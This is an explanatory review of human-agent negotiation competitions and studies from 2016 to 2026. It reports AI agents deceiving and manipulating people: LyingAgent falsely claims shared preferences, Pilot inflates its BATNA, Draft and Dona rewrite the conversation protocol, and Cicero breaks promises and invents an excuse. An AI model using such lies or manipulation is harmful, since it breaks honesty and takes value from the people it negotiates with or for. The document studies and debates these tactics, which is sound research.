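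*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) sets out the theory. It assumes that people want deals that are fair and not wasteful, and that they will say what they want if the other side does the same. A liar can then learn the other party's preferences while revealing as little as possible, and find the false preferences that bring the liar the most while the deal still looks fair and efficient to the other party. The paper proves that the best false preferences are an exact copy of the other party's if every issue has the same number of items and preferences are simple rankings. The league's issues had 3, 2, 6 and 3 items, so the proof does not cover them, and copying the person's preferences was only a rule of thumb.

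A liar who copies the other party's preferences is also easy to believe, because the lie confirms the fixed-pie bias that most negotiators start with. The agent can appear to reciprocate while lying. For example, it asks whether the person prefers apples to oranges and, when they say yes, replies that it does too.

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson tested whether people would fall for this. They had 75 people read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit and imagine being one of the parties. Everyone read the same final offer, and only the opponent's statements about its preferences differed. When the opponent falsely claimed to share the participant's preferences, 88 per cent accepted. When it told the truth, which showed that it was keeping most of the gain from trade, 58 per cent accepted. When it asked questions and revealed nothing, 56 per cent accepted. Participants rated the lying opponent's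 offer as fairer than the honest one's, 3.73 against 2.81 out of 5, but trusted the two about equally. The negotiation was imaginary, so participants risked nothing.

A suspicious negotiator can test the claim by offering to swap bundles with the agent. In the example, if the agent had told the truth, the swap would lower its score by only 1 point, from 25 to 24. Its actual score would fall from 34 to 15. The agent must either accept a bad deal or refuse one that, by its own account, is almost as good as the original.

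### What a 70/30 split implies

The agent in the example gets 34 of 58 joint points, or 59 per cent. Mell and colleagues report that LyingAgent's real splits were much closer to 70/30, which is a larger share than an agent should be able to get with a well-disguised lie.

If both sides seem to value the items in the same way, a deal looks fair only if the person gets at least half of what they would earn by taking everything. The agent can't earn more than its own maximum, which in this league equaled the person's, so the most unequal result that still looks fair is two to one, or 67/33. The theory paper's fruit example reaches that limit. One party values three apples and three oranges at $5 each, while the other values the apples at $10 each and the oranges at nothing. If the second party pretends to like all the fruit equally, "concedes" the oranges and takes the apples, it earns $30 and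 the first party earns $15.

A participant who ended up with only 30 per cent of the joint points must have earned at most 43 per cent of their own maximum. In the four-issue example, a split close to 70/30 would leave the person with all of A and one C item, worth 17 points, and the agent with the rest, worth 41. Even by the values the agent pretended to have, the person would get 17 points and the agent 32. If the reported figure is right, some participants accepted deals that should have looked uneven to them even if they believed the lie. The agent's friendliness and the ten-minute limit may have helped it get those deals. The league can't separate these causes because its agents differed from one another in many ways. However, Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2017), in *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, tested the lie under controlled conditions and also found that the lying agent gained points while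 seeming fair.

### Why the liar has to listen

The lie fails if the agent misjudges what the person wants. Suppose it wrongly believes the person cares about B more than A. It offers both B items as a concession, keeps all of A and D, and takes four C items. This deal would earn the agent 35 points, one more than the lie earns when the agent judges the person correctly. But the person would get 14 points and would value the agent's share at 35, so almost nobody would consider the deal fair.

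Lying too early is also risky. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson describe an agent that claims to like apples best but actually likes them least, then learns that the other side does too. It can now accept the apples it doesn't want or admit that it lied. In their simulated negotiations over five issues, the fixed-pie lie did best when the agent had asked enough questions to know the other side's whole ranking. At some earlier points, an honest agent earned more.

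The league data fit this account. LyingAgent generally scored lower the more offers it made, but when it made many offers it did better if the person had stated many preferences and much worse if they had not. An agent that keeps making offers based on a wrong guess about those preferences may be showing the person that its supposed sacrifices are worth little. The pattern comes from only 21 negotiations (p = 0.044), and the organisers looked for it after the event. Causation could also run the other way, since a disagreeable person who rejects everything and explains nothing will draw more counter-offers from the agent.

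The other agents made little use of what people told them, though it could have helped both sides find a better trade. Mell and colleagues found no sign that Pinocchio, Cena, Wotan or Murphy scored higher when participants stated more preferences, and Elphaba scored lower. Only LyingAgent showed a benefit, once the analysis controlled for the number of offers it had made.

Participants could also lie, and a better score improved their chances in the lottery. IAGO records whether a stated preference matches the points the organisers assigned, and false statements were uncommon. People also made few offers, so their statements were the main evidence of what they wanted. Pinocchio had no defence against a consistent lie, but hardly anyone seems to have tried one in 2017.

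People are not always so truthful. Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, cites an exercise in which 96 business students, playing a truck manufacturer, knew that a part would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract was likely to last, 55 per cent lied, 43 per cent concealed the truth and 2 per cent told it. Their role gave them an obvious reason to deceive another person about a fact. The league participants had ten minutes, a menu of phrases and a small prize, and many may never have thought of lying about which items they wanted.

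### Accepted practice or exploitation

Whether LyingAgent did anything wrong depends on an older dispute about negotiation between people. Defenders of bluffing often appeal to consent. Sherwood traces the debate to Albert Carr, who compared business to poker in 1968 and argued that its rules don't entitle anyone to the truth. Thomas Carson later wrote that negotiators give up the ordinary assurance that what they say is true, and Alan Strudler argued that they may lie about the worst terms they would accept. By this standard, LyingAgent did what a competent opponent should expect.

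Professional rules for American lawyers leave room for this view. Lawyers must be truthful with others when acting for a client, but the official comment in Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1* notes that, by convention, negotiators don't ordinarily take estimates of price or value as statements of material fact. White (1980), in *Machiavelli and the Bar*, examined truthfulness when the profession was about to adopt its first explicit rules on negotiation. White holds that successful negotiators stand out for their capacity "both to mislead and not to be misled", a line quoted in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*. A claim to want A more than D is close to an estimate of value, so a lawyer might get away with making it falsely.

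Gratch, Nazari and Johnson report the exemption for lawyers alongside the objection that such lies are unethical even when legal, because they harm the other party. They also mention a middle position, that a negotiator may not misstate preferences in words but may convey the same false impression through displays of emotion. Their stated aim is to teach people to recognise such tactics by practising against agents that use them.

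Sherwood argues that a lie in a business negotiation is as wrong as a lie anywhere else, unless something weightier justifies it. If everyone had silently agreed that lying was allowed, Sherwood reasons, saying so openly should make no difference. But if LyingAgent had begun by announcing that its statements about its preferences might be false, people would have had little reason to believe them, and giving up the A items would no longer have looked like a sacrifice. The lie worked because participants took the statements at face value, so they probably had not agreed to be deceived. Participants also rarely lied themselves, but this is weaker evidence, since they may simply not have considered lying.

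Sherwood also rejects the defence of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in a client's interest. A designer could use this defence for an agent that bargains on a user's behalf, by saying that the agent owes honesty to its user and nothing to the person it bargains with. LyingAgent had no client in the league. It did what Nazari had programmed it to do in a research competition, so any intention to deceive was Nazari's.

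*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments with language models that negotiate for users, treats it as ordinary strategy when an agent presents its user's mild preference as a firm condition. Threatening to turn to other buyers who don't exist counts as misaligned behaviour, meaning undesirable conduct towards the user or the other side. The fixed-pie lie falls between the two. Like the first tactic, it concerns only what the agent wants, but it reverses the truth instead of exaggerating it.

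A language model can tell this kind of lie without a script. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) includes an example in which two countries negotiate over a river, and the model representing one of them has instructions to deceive. That country cares most about irrigation and very little about hydropower, which is the other country's top priority. It claims that hydropower is critical to it, and finishes with more points than its counterpart. The average advantage from lying may be small, though. In 3,270 deals between language models, Zhu and colleagues found that the side that lied more took a slightly larger share of the surplus, about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lie rates.

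### A league that rewards deception

In 2026 ANAC's agent-only league asked entrants to build an agent that misleads its opponent and still gets a good deal (*Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026*, 2026). In the rules' example, Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes the reverse. If both are honest, Anna might take the cherries and Bart the bananas, and they might split the apples evenly. If Anna instead tells a fixed-pie lie, pretending that bananas are her favourite too, she can offer them to Bart as a compromise and keep all the apples and cherries.

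The agents take turns making offers and can't talk, so their bids have to do the misleading. Each agent also estimates its opponent's utility function. Agent A's score is

(u(o) − r) / (max u − r) + τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B))

The first term, the value of the deal, is A's gain over its reservation value r divided by the most it could have gained. If r is 10 in the four-issue example, this term is 19/39, or 0.49, for the honest 29–29 trade and 24/39, or 0.62, for the lie that brings in 34 points.

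The second term divides one extra point between the two agents. τ(A) measures how accurately A ranks the possible deals by their worth to B, from 0 for a completely reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. τ(B) measures how accurately B ranks them by their worth to A. If A scores 0.8 and B, having been misled, scores 0.4, A receives two thirds of the point and B one third. An agent therefore gains by estimating its opponent's preferences accurately and by hiding its own. An agent with no opponent model gets none of the extra point, however well it hides its preferences.

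ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) shows 39 teams registered for the edition that ended in August 2026, alongside a default agent supplied for comparison. Every team could read the rules before entering, so the consent that Sherwood finds missing in business negotiations was explicit here. The agents being lied to were programs whose designers had been told to expect deception.

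## The leagues of 2018 to 2022, with repeated negotiations

Participants in the 2017 league negotiated with an agent only once, so angering someone did not hurt the agent later. Outside the laboratory, people often bargain with the same party again and may remember how it treated them. From 2018, the organisers therefore had each participant negotiate with the same agent three times in a row, for up to 7 minutes each time. An agent that took too much in the first negotiation could now do worse in the next two as a result.

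*The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) describes the first league with this design. The organisers ranked agents by their total points over the three negotiations and dropped the prize for likeability. They reasoned that if being liked helps an agent get better deals later, the agent's total already reflects that benefit. They still measured likeability after each negotiation, with the same three questions as in 2017.

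The task kept its 2017 structure, though the order of the four issues could change between negotiations. The designers knew in advance that all three negotiations would be worth the same in total, so no single one could decide the result. About 25 people from Mechanical Turk negotiated with each agent, and the organisers recruited more when needed to keep at least 19 per agent.

Ten agents from universities in Israel, China and the United Kingdom entered. Pinocchio, again the baseline, behaved the same way in all three negotiations, but some of the designers had planned for the repetition. Morty stalled in the first negotiation to gather information, which it then used to decide how fast to concede in the next two. Athena refused to concede to aggressive people, but forgave more in the early negotiations to try to teach them to cooperate. Glinda, a successor to the 2017 agent Elphaba, relied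 on friendliness.

### A favour given and a favour called in

Equalist, by a team from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, won with an average of 89.72 points over the three negotiations. Pinocchio averaged 72.82, and the mean for all agents was 76.96. Equalist's lead over XDS, the runner-up, was statistically significant. In every negotiation, XDS looked for deals that were good for both sides.

Equalist won by trading favours. It offered the person a very good deal in the first negotiation in exchange for a very good deal for itself in the second. It bargained hard in the third, when the person had no later negotiation in which to retaliate. In the table below, the third-negotiation scores for Equalist and Emma, the lowest scorer, are their totals minus their first two scores.

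| Agent | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalist | 24.5 | 36.1 | 29.1 | 89.72 |
| Mean of all agents | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.9 | 76.96 |
| Emma | 25.4 | 20.5 | 22.5 | 68.35 |

About three quarters of Equalist's advantage over the average agent came from the second negotiation, when it called in the favour, which the average agent didn't have. Equalist earned 24.5 points in the first negotiation, only 0.3 below the mean, though Mell and colleagues describe that result as somewhat poor.

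The four-issue example from the earlier sections shows where the profit comes from. Suppose the normal result is an even split, 26 points each. In the first negotiation, the agent gives the person one extra C item, worth 5 points to either side, so the person gets 31 and the agent 21. If the person returns one C item in the second negotiation, each side finishes with a total of 52 points, the same as with no favours. If the person returns two, the person gets 16 and the agent 36 in the second negotiation, for totals of 47 and 57.

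Mell and colleagues call the tactic cross-game logrolling. Unlike ordinary logrolling, the exchange in this example creates no value, because a C item is worth the same to both sides in both negotiations. The agent gains only if the person gives up more than they get in return.

Mell and colleagues suggest that people overpaid because they understand that they should return a favour but have trouble tracking how much they owe, so they use rough rules. The scores fit this explanation, but the league did not test it directly. Nobody asked participants how large they thought the first favour was, or whether they felt they had repaid it. Equalist's method also failed with some people, and its hard bargaining in the third negotiation added to its total without any favour. Controlled experiments on favours, described in a later section, can separate these effects.

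Agents whose scores varied more between negotiations tended to finish further ahead of their human opponents (p = 0.002). Mell and colleagues attribute this pattern largely to Equalist, so it may not show that alternating between generosity and toughness works in general.

The overall averages show little sign that people punished agents for earlier behaviour. Agents earned slightly more in the second and third negotiations than in the first. Emma's score fell by almost 5 points after the first negotiation, but people had no obvious reason to take revenge on it, given its design. It judged offers by the number of items in the first half of each negotiation and by their value in the second half.

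Equalist also outscored its human opponents on average. Tim Baarslag, a co-founder of the competition, recalls in the BBC's *Like a good deal?* that people easily outperformed the agents "in the first years". If he was including the human leagues, the winning agents were exceptions from the start, because LyingAgent had already taken the larger share of the points in 2017.

### Winning, being liked and the size of the pie

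The 2017 results suggested that agents that took more points were less popular. The 2018 averages for individual agents fit this pattern only loosely. On a likeability scale from 3 to 21, Glinda scored highest, at 17.7, and Quirinal lowest, at 12.2, although Quirinal generally looked for mutually beneficial deals. Pinocchio scored 15.8, above the average of 14.4, but earned fewer points than the average agent.

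Mell and colleagues then looked at the individual results of 240 participants. They measured winning by the agent's points minus the person's, and used joint points to measure how much of the integrative potential the two sides had found. People liked the agent less when it finished further ahead (p < 0.01) and more when the two sides earned more joint points (p < 0.001).

The link between the agent's lead and its likeability also depended on the joint points, a statistically significant interaction (p = 0.018). Agents with a large lead were less popular when joint points were high, but not when joint points were low.

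Four deals from the running example illustrate the comparison.

| Deal | Person | Agent | Joint points | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every issue split as evenly as possible | 26 | 26 | 52 | 0 |
| The same, but one more C item to the agent | 21 | 31 | 52 | 10 |
| All of A for all of D, the rest halved | 29 | 29 | 58 | 0 |
| The same trade, but one more C item to the agent | 24 | 34 | 58 | 10 |

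The agent leads by 10 points in both of the lopsided deals. If people behaved as they did in 2018, this lead would make the agent less popular when the person gets 24 points and the agent gets 34, but not when the person gets only 21 and the agent gets 31.

Mell and colleagues are inconsistent about negotiations with low joint points. They report in the results section that winning went with higher likeability, but write in the discussion that there was no correlation. They report no separate test for these negotiations, and the interaction test shows only that the relationship differed between high and low joint points. It is therefore safer to conclude that a lead did less harm to an agent's popularity when little joint value had been found, and that the evidence that people prefer agents that beat them is weak.

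Mell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people who fail to find the integrative potential are less aware that they are losing, and so have less reason to blame the agent. In the 21–31 deal, a person who assumes the agent shares their values would think it had earned 28 points, and would see a gap of 7 points instead of 10. Someone who has found the trade of A for D knows the agent wants D items, and can better judge how much it got.

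The other explanation is that people care less about fairness when nobody has enlarged the pie. They may accept a lopsided division of a small total, but get angry if they help create extra value and the agent then takes most of it. Mell and colleagues think earlier experiments on the fixed-pie lie give this explanation some support. Asking participants to estimate the agent's score would help distinguish the two explanations, because only the first depends on people underestimating it.

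Either way, finding joint value gives agents more points to claim, but claiming those points seems to make people dislike them, which could hurt the agents in the next negotiation. According to Mell and colleagues, Equalist avoided this problem by seeking deals that were lopsided but mostly distributive, first in the person's favour and then in its own. Its popularity did not seem to suffer. The risk of being disliked gives an agent a reason to leave joint value undiscovered. In the example, an agent that settles for 31 points instead of 34 gives up 3 points to avoid resentment, and the person loses 3 points as well.

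The argument assumes that winning makes people dislike an agent. Mell and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could run the other way. A later section on what league results can establish discusses this problem.

### Agents that set the rules of the conversation

In 2018 an agent that learned someone's preferences in the first negotiation had an advantage in the other two. The organisers wanted to reward cooperation more than learning, so in 2019 they allowed preferences to differ between negotiations, according to ANAC's *Tenth International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition* (2019). Aydoğan and colleagues add that each of the four issues now had 4 to 8 items, and that the largest joint gains were available by trading between the first and third negotiations.

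Trading across negotiations can create value when preferences change. Suppose a C item is worth 5 points to the person and 2 to the agent in the first negotiation, and the reverse in the third. They would normally split six C items equally each time. If the agent gives up its three in the first negotiation, it loses 6 points and the person gains 15. If the person returns the favour in the third, the gains and losses are reversed, and each finishes 9 points better off. However, the agent has to trust the person to do so, because IAGO did not enforce informal promises.

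The two agents that stood out in 2019 did so for a different reason: they changed how the conversation worked. Draft, from the University of Tulsa, came first. It required people to describe their preferences in a set order. Dona, from Ariel University and the College of Management Academic Studies in Israel, came second. It changed the interface to tell people to answer its questions with the emoji buttons, which were meant for expressing emotions.

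Participants went along with both. Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that people are inclined to follow protocol changes made by an automated counterpart, and that a negotiation needs a clear protocol that agents can't manipulate.

People who complied gave the agents information about their preferences. A person who ranks all four issues narrows the 24 possible orders to one. In 2017 LyingAgent had done better with people who happened to state many preferences, whereas Draft made stating them part of the procedure. Dona had people answer with the emoji buttons, which let it ask questions that the platform's fixed menu of replies did not cover.

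Why people complied is less clear. They may have mistaken the agent's instruction for a rule of the platform because it appeared in the interface, and people on Mechanical Turk earn money by following instructions. The league also had no human negotiators giving the same instructions, so it can't show whether people defer more to a machine than to another person. It does show that an agent can gain an advantage before anyone makes an offer.

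Aydoğan and colleagues announced that they had used the lessons of 2019 to improve IAGO's interface, and that in 2020 the protocol would be set at the start of the interaction. They also planned to let participants choose their own preferences, which would be more realistic and force designers to prepare for many different negotiations.

### Pilot, the winner in 2020

The organisers objected to agents that rewrote the protocol, but they allowed deception. Mell (2020), in *CFP Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (Human-Agent League)*, listed lying about preferences, exchanging favours and hard bargaining as tactics that designers could use. Mell sent the call to researchers who build agents, not to the people who would negotiate with those agents.

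The league apparently drew 15 entries. Because of the pandemic, ANAC (2020) postponed the deadline to July and planned to announce the winners in an online session in January 2021. The winner was Pilot, which Chawla and Lucas (2020) describe in detail in *Pilot*. Both worked at the University of Southern California, where Mell and Gratch had built IAGO, so the organisers' own university had produced another winner.

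Pilot took control of the conversation in a friendlier way than Draft did. It pushed people to state some of their preferences before it would discuss offers, using phrases such as "Let me help you out" to seem experienced and helpful. Chawla and Lucas based this approach on the results of earlier leagues, in which people had mostly told the truth and made few offers. Pilot answered honestly when asked about its own preferences but never volunteered them, so a person who didn't ask could reveal a lot without learning much about what Pilot wanted.

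Once Pilot had an idea of what the person wanted, it made a high opening offer and then gave up the items it valued least, one by one. Knowing the person's preferences let it open with an offer more likely to succeed than a demand for everything. It opened the later negotiations with higher demands than the first. Like Wotan in 2017, it made only complete offers, to save time.

Chawla and Lucas also changed how the baseline agent exchanged favours. By 2020 the baseline asked for a favour early, and if the person agreed, it claimed only one valuable item. Pilot waited to ask until the person had shared some preferences. If the person then agreed, Pilot could propose a complete deal that greatly favoured itself. When repaying a favour, Pilot started from a reasonable complete offer and conceded three more items.

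Equalist had done a favour first and asked for one in return later, while Pilot asked for a favour first and repaid it later. Asking first removes the risk that the person will take a favour and return nothing, but the person has to agree before receiving anything. Chawla and Lucas recognised that selfish people might refuse, or that the request might even backfire. So they tried to put people in a cooperative mood by having Pilot remind them that their joint decisions would determine how many points both sides earned.

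Pilot did lie about its BATNA. When asked what it would get without a deal, it gave 1.5 times the true figure. In the running example, suppose that each side's BATNA is worth 10 points and that both want to divide the surplus from the A-for-D trade equally. With honest figures, each gets 29 points. If the agent claims a BATNA of 15, an equal division of the apparent surplus gives the person 26.5 points and the agent 31.5. The lie moves 2.5 points from the person to the agent, half as many as the fixed-pie lie did in the same example.

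A false BATNA is simpler to use than a fixed-pie lie because the agent doesn't need to know what the other side wants. It can also prevent a deal. If both BATNAs were really worth 28 points, the 29–29 trade would be the only deal acceptable to both sides. If the agent claimed that its BATNA was worth 42, no deal could give it that much and still leave the person with 28, so a person who believed the claim would have no reason to continue.

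Pilot showed moderate emotions in the first two negotiations to maintain a good relationship. In the third it showed anger when the person rejected its offers, because earlier research had found that anger can win concessions. Like Equalist, it became tougher when there was no future negotiation to lose. The organisers had introduced repetition to make agents consider the relationship, but because there were exactly three negotiations, designers knew when the relationship would end.

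Chawla and Lucas attribute Pilot's victory to its combination of favours, a good opponent model and a positive image. They do not report testing each feature separately, so the anger or the false BATNA may have contributed little or nothing. Some people may never have asked about the BATNA.

### A spoken league with two sellers

In 2020 ANAC also held a league called HUMAINE, in which a human buyer haggled aloud with two competing seller agents. The buyer had a budget for eggs, flour and other ingredients, and scored points for the cakes and pancakes they could make. Each seller's score was its profit, the price it received minus the cost of the goods, according to HUMAINE's technical documentation. *HUMAINE* (Divekar, Su and colleagues, 2020) describes the original design, with life-size figures on a panoramic screen and cameras that tracked the buyer's head to work out which seller they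 were addressing. That seller had to answer first, but the other could then offer a lower price. The buyer could thus discover that a price was too high without knowing the seller's costs, a protection that participants in the main league lacked. In a trial with simple agents, 13 students rated the experience 4.38 out of 5 on average for likeability. RPI's *HUMAINE 2020 Call for Participation* (2020) explains that the pandemic forced the organisers to move the competition to a web browser. According to the call, the best agents might be "fun, pleasant, or subtly manipulative", and there was an extra prize for the most socially adept or engaging one. Sellers couldn't recognise a buyer from an earlier round, so they couldn't ask for old favours to be returned. Five teams entered, and Companion, a team of two master's students, won, according to Özyeğin University's *We Are Awarded The First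 Prize In Two Categories*.

### What is on record for 2021 and 2022

The public record becomes much thinner after 2020. For that year, Baarslag (2022) published an archive of logs and negotiation scenarios from all five leagues, *Results from the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC 2020)*. For 2021, ANAC (2021) lists 11 entries to the human-agent league and three winners. Agent Naji, from Bar-Ilan University, came first, followed by FairTrader, from the University of Tulsa, and Doctor Strange, from the College of Management Academic Studies. All three institutions had produced successful agents before, including Equalist, Draft and Dona. ANAC's list gives no scores and does not describe the strategies, so readers can't tell from it whether favours, lies or control of the conversation decided the result.

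It is doubtful whether the human-agent league took place in 2022. ANAC (2022) issued a call for participation in April of that year, naming Mell as the league's organiser. TU Delft's overview, *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC)*, also lists the league, with repeated negotiations against a human opponent. But the programme and winners that ANAC (2022) published for the event in Vienna cover only two leagues, one for agents negotiating with each other and one for supply chains. ANAC's 2026 call gives 2022 as the last year of the human-agent leagues on IAGO, but that date may include an edition that the organisers announced and never held. The last IAGO league with published winners was in 2021.

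## Tournaments with language models

In August 2022, four months after ANAC's last call for entries on the IAGO platform, researchers at Meta entered an agent called Cicero in an online league for the board game Diplomacy. Cicero used a language model to write its replies, and its opponents could type whatever they liked instead of choosing messages from a menu, as people in the IAGO leagues had done.

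### Cicero, and whether it lied

Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding a European power. Before every turn they negotiate in private, though no promise is binding, then write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. The players compete for a fixed number of territories, so the group as a whole can't gain, but two players who support each other's moves can both advance at the expense of a third.

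*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Meta's Diplomacy team, 2022) describes an agent called Cicero. Cicero first predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversation, using a model trained on games between people. A planning procedure then searched for moves that would do well against those predictions while staying close to how people play. The resulting plan included the moves Cicero intended to make and the moves it would try to get the player it was messaging to make. The language model wrote a message to suit both. Filters then discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would have weakened Cicero's position. Cicero revised its plan as the conversation went on, and could do so several times before the end of a turn.

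Cicero planned its actions before it generated messages, as the older bargaining agents did. A planning procedure chose the moves, and the language model wrote the messages.

Kraus and Lehmann's Diplomat had played Diplomacy in the 1980s, but the games took too long for a statistical test. Meta's team chose a league with five-minute turns, where Cicero played 40 games against 82 people. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the points in a game, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. Seven equally strong players would average 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It played anonymously, and no player's messages during the games showed any suspicion that it was a program.

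Good moves could explain much of Cicero's success in the league. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed the people, but the researchers found it weak at persuasion and deception and concluded that it relied on strategy. Its league score is therefore poor evidence that a language model could persuade people to give up points in an ordinary negotiation.

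Meta's team tried to make Cicero truthful by tying its messages to its plans, and described it as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it spoke with. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *AI deception*. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack.

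The disagreement is partly about when a promise counts as a lie. Cicero was designed to send messages that matched its plan at the time of writing. If the plan changed afterwards, Cicero could break its word without having sent a false message, and it had no duty to warn anyone. Park and colleagues argue that this can't excuse the North Sea episode, because Cicero made the arrangement with Germany before it reassured England. Meta's team also acknowledged that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans, so the system didn't always meet its own standard.

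Park and colleagues also describe an exchange in which a player asked Cicero where it had been after a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes. It replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Checking messages against planned moves doesn't prevent this kind of falsehood. Diplomacy players expect others to lie about their moves, so they had consented to deception more clearly than the people who met LyingAgent in 2017, but they had less reason to expect falsehoods unrelated to the game.

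### A pilot that ranked the people

ANAC's own human-agent series resumed in August 2025 with the pilot of the Human-Agent Negotiation League (HAN). The pilot ranked people by their results against agents, whereas the earlier leagues had ranked the agents. It offered the top-ranked people a share of up to $1,000.

According to ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025), attendees at IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, in Montreal could register at a booth or online and negotiate as often as they liked over three days. The agent made the first offer, and the two sides then took turns. If they hadn't agreed after five minutes or 100 offers, or if either side walked out, the person got only what their BATNA was worth.

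*[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes the three scenarios: a trade negotiation modelled on ANAC's supply-chain league, the division of survival tools on an island, and the division of groceries. The paper reports 1,456 negotiations, while the website reports 1,452 by 27 participants.

| Scenario | Negotiations | Person's mean score (out of 100) | Ended in agreement (%) |
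|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 446 | 36.45 | 49 |
| Island | 477 | 30.93 | 47 |
| Grocery | 529 | 29.75 | 40 |

Overall, only about 45 per cent of the negotiations ended in a deal. People may have turned down deals they could have reached, because the organisers counted only each person's best few results in each scenario. Someone who disliked the agent's offers could hold out, fail and start again, losing little but time. If failed negotiations counted as zero in the table, the people who did reach deals averaged about 74 points in the trade and grocery scenarios and 66 on the island, which would fit this explanation.

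ANAC reported that heavy traffic also made some negotiations fail suddenly on the last morning, and that a restart may have cut off others the day before. The published totals combine these technical failures with negotiations in which someone walked out or ran out of time.

Hossein Savari of the University of Tehran and Shota Takayama, from a university in Tokyo, shared the prize with scores of 95.6 and 95.4. Savari recorded 177 negotiations and Takayama 203. The five highest-ranked people were the only ones to record more than 100 negotiations, and together they recorded more than half of all negotiations. Practice may have made them better, but people who were doing well also had more reason to continue, and every extra attempt gave them another chance of a result good enough to count.

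A results page showed these participants how many points the agent had earned, an advantage few people have outside the laboratory. For part of the first day, though, a display fault made it show the person's own points instead. A person who negotiates dozens of times with such feedback can learn which concessions lose the agent few points. Some participants had also built negotiating agents themselves. According to Aydoğan and colleagues, Takayama had built one of the three agents that tied for first place in a track of that year's supply-chain league.

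The pilot shows that determined people can get very good results from automated agents if they can try again. Aydoğan and colleagues call it a rare benchmark of agents against human negotiators and conclude that agents need to be more "explainable", but they don't report the agents' scores or what people thought of the agents.

### HAN 2026

The first full edition, in 2026, went back to ranking agents and added free text, which either side could use to explain an offer or argue against the last one. In one version of ANAC's call for submissions, agents would first negotiate with language models playing people with various personalities, and selected agents would then negotiate with people recruited online. In another version, the simulated round is optional, depending on how many teams entered.

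The people used a new web interface that charts how the value of the offers to them changes during the negotiation, shows how offers are distributed and helps them identify possible deals. ANAC says these aids are meant to encourage rational behaviour, and it also planned prizes for the best human negotiators. The tools make a person less likely to accept a bad deal because of faulty arithmetic, but they can't protect against an agent that lies about its preferences.

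ANAC's *HAN 2026 Template Documentation* (2026) required every entrant who used a language model to use qwen3:4b-instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Entrants could rewrite the model's instructions and adjust settings such as how varied its replies were. Because teams couldn't win by paying for a stronger model, the league tests how well they designed their agents. It also means we can learn little from the results about how the strongest models would do against people.

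The documentation includes several example agents that divide the work between rules and language in different ways:

- In the simplest, the language model makes every decision and writes every message.
- Another places the model on top of a stubborn Boulware strategy. The model can draw on the strategy's choices and adapt them.
- A third has no language model. It follows the same Boulware strategy and fills in prepared sentences, such as one saying that a price of 20 is too high and proposing 30.
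- The traditional agents estimate the other side's preferences from its offers, or simply hold out for the best outcome and accept anything worth more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An entrant could also have the software calculate the value of the other side's last offer and insert the figure into the model's instructions, so that a small model does not have to do the arithmetic.

A few sentences in the prompt are enough to change an agent's manner. One sample prompt contains instructions to drive hard bargains, begin with the agent's best possible outcome and concede reluctantly as time runs out. Another contains instructions to look for deals that benefit both sides and explain the agent's reasoning in a friendly way. The practice software reports an agent's advantage, which is its points minus its BATNA. It also reports how inaccurate the agent makes the other side's model of its preferences,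 as in the deception contest that ANAC ran between agents that year. Neither version of the call for the human league lists deception as something the league would reward.

ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) reports that the organisers announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026. They gave awards for individual advantage and for subjective evaluation, the human partners' judgement of the agent. The second award restores the separate recognition for being liked that the organisers had dropped in 2018.

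ANAC keeps the final standings in its archive of the 2026 edition. They are easy to confuse with the leaderboard on the league's public page, which comes from a single automated run of 576 negotiations rather than the final with human participants. An agent called Closerv22 came first on that leaderboard. NegotiatorX came second but is not among the 19 agents listed in the official competition, because its name broke the rules.

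ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results*, the record of these automated runs, gives further reasons for caution. Each agent negotiated 24 times per run, whether 20 agents had entered or 24, which suggests a fixed panel of simulated partners, though ANAC doesn't identify them. Closerv22 came first in the run shown on the leaderboard but fifth, seventh and thirteenth in the three runs listed before it. Individual results ranged from 0 to 10,000 points, so averages over 24 negotiations are unreliable. The gap between first and fifteenth place on the leaderboard, about 1,220 points, is only about one standard error and could easily arise by chance.

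The recorded times suggest that some teams made little use of the language model. NegotiatorX came first or second in five of the nine runs listed, and took less than a tenth of a second in each. A language model can hardly write a reply that quickly, so NegotiatorX probably relied on rules and prepared phrases. ANAC's default agent, supplied for comparison, took more than a minute and usually came last. Only the rounds with human participants could test whether people respond differently to prepared phrases than simulated partners do.

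### Prompts from 253 entrants

*Advancing AI Negotiations* describes a competition, led by researchers at MIT, in which every entrant also used the same language model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini. The 253 entrants came from more than 50 countries, and many had no background in computing. Each wrote instructions for an agent without knowing every scenario it would face. The agents then negotiated with each other over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. The paper reports about 120,000 negotiations.

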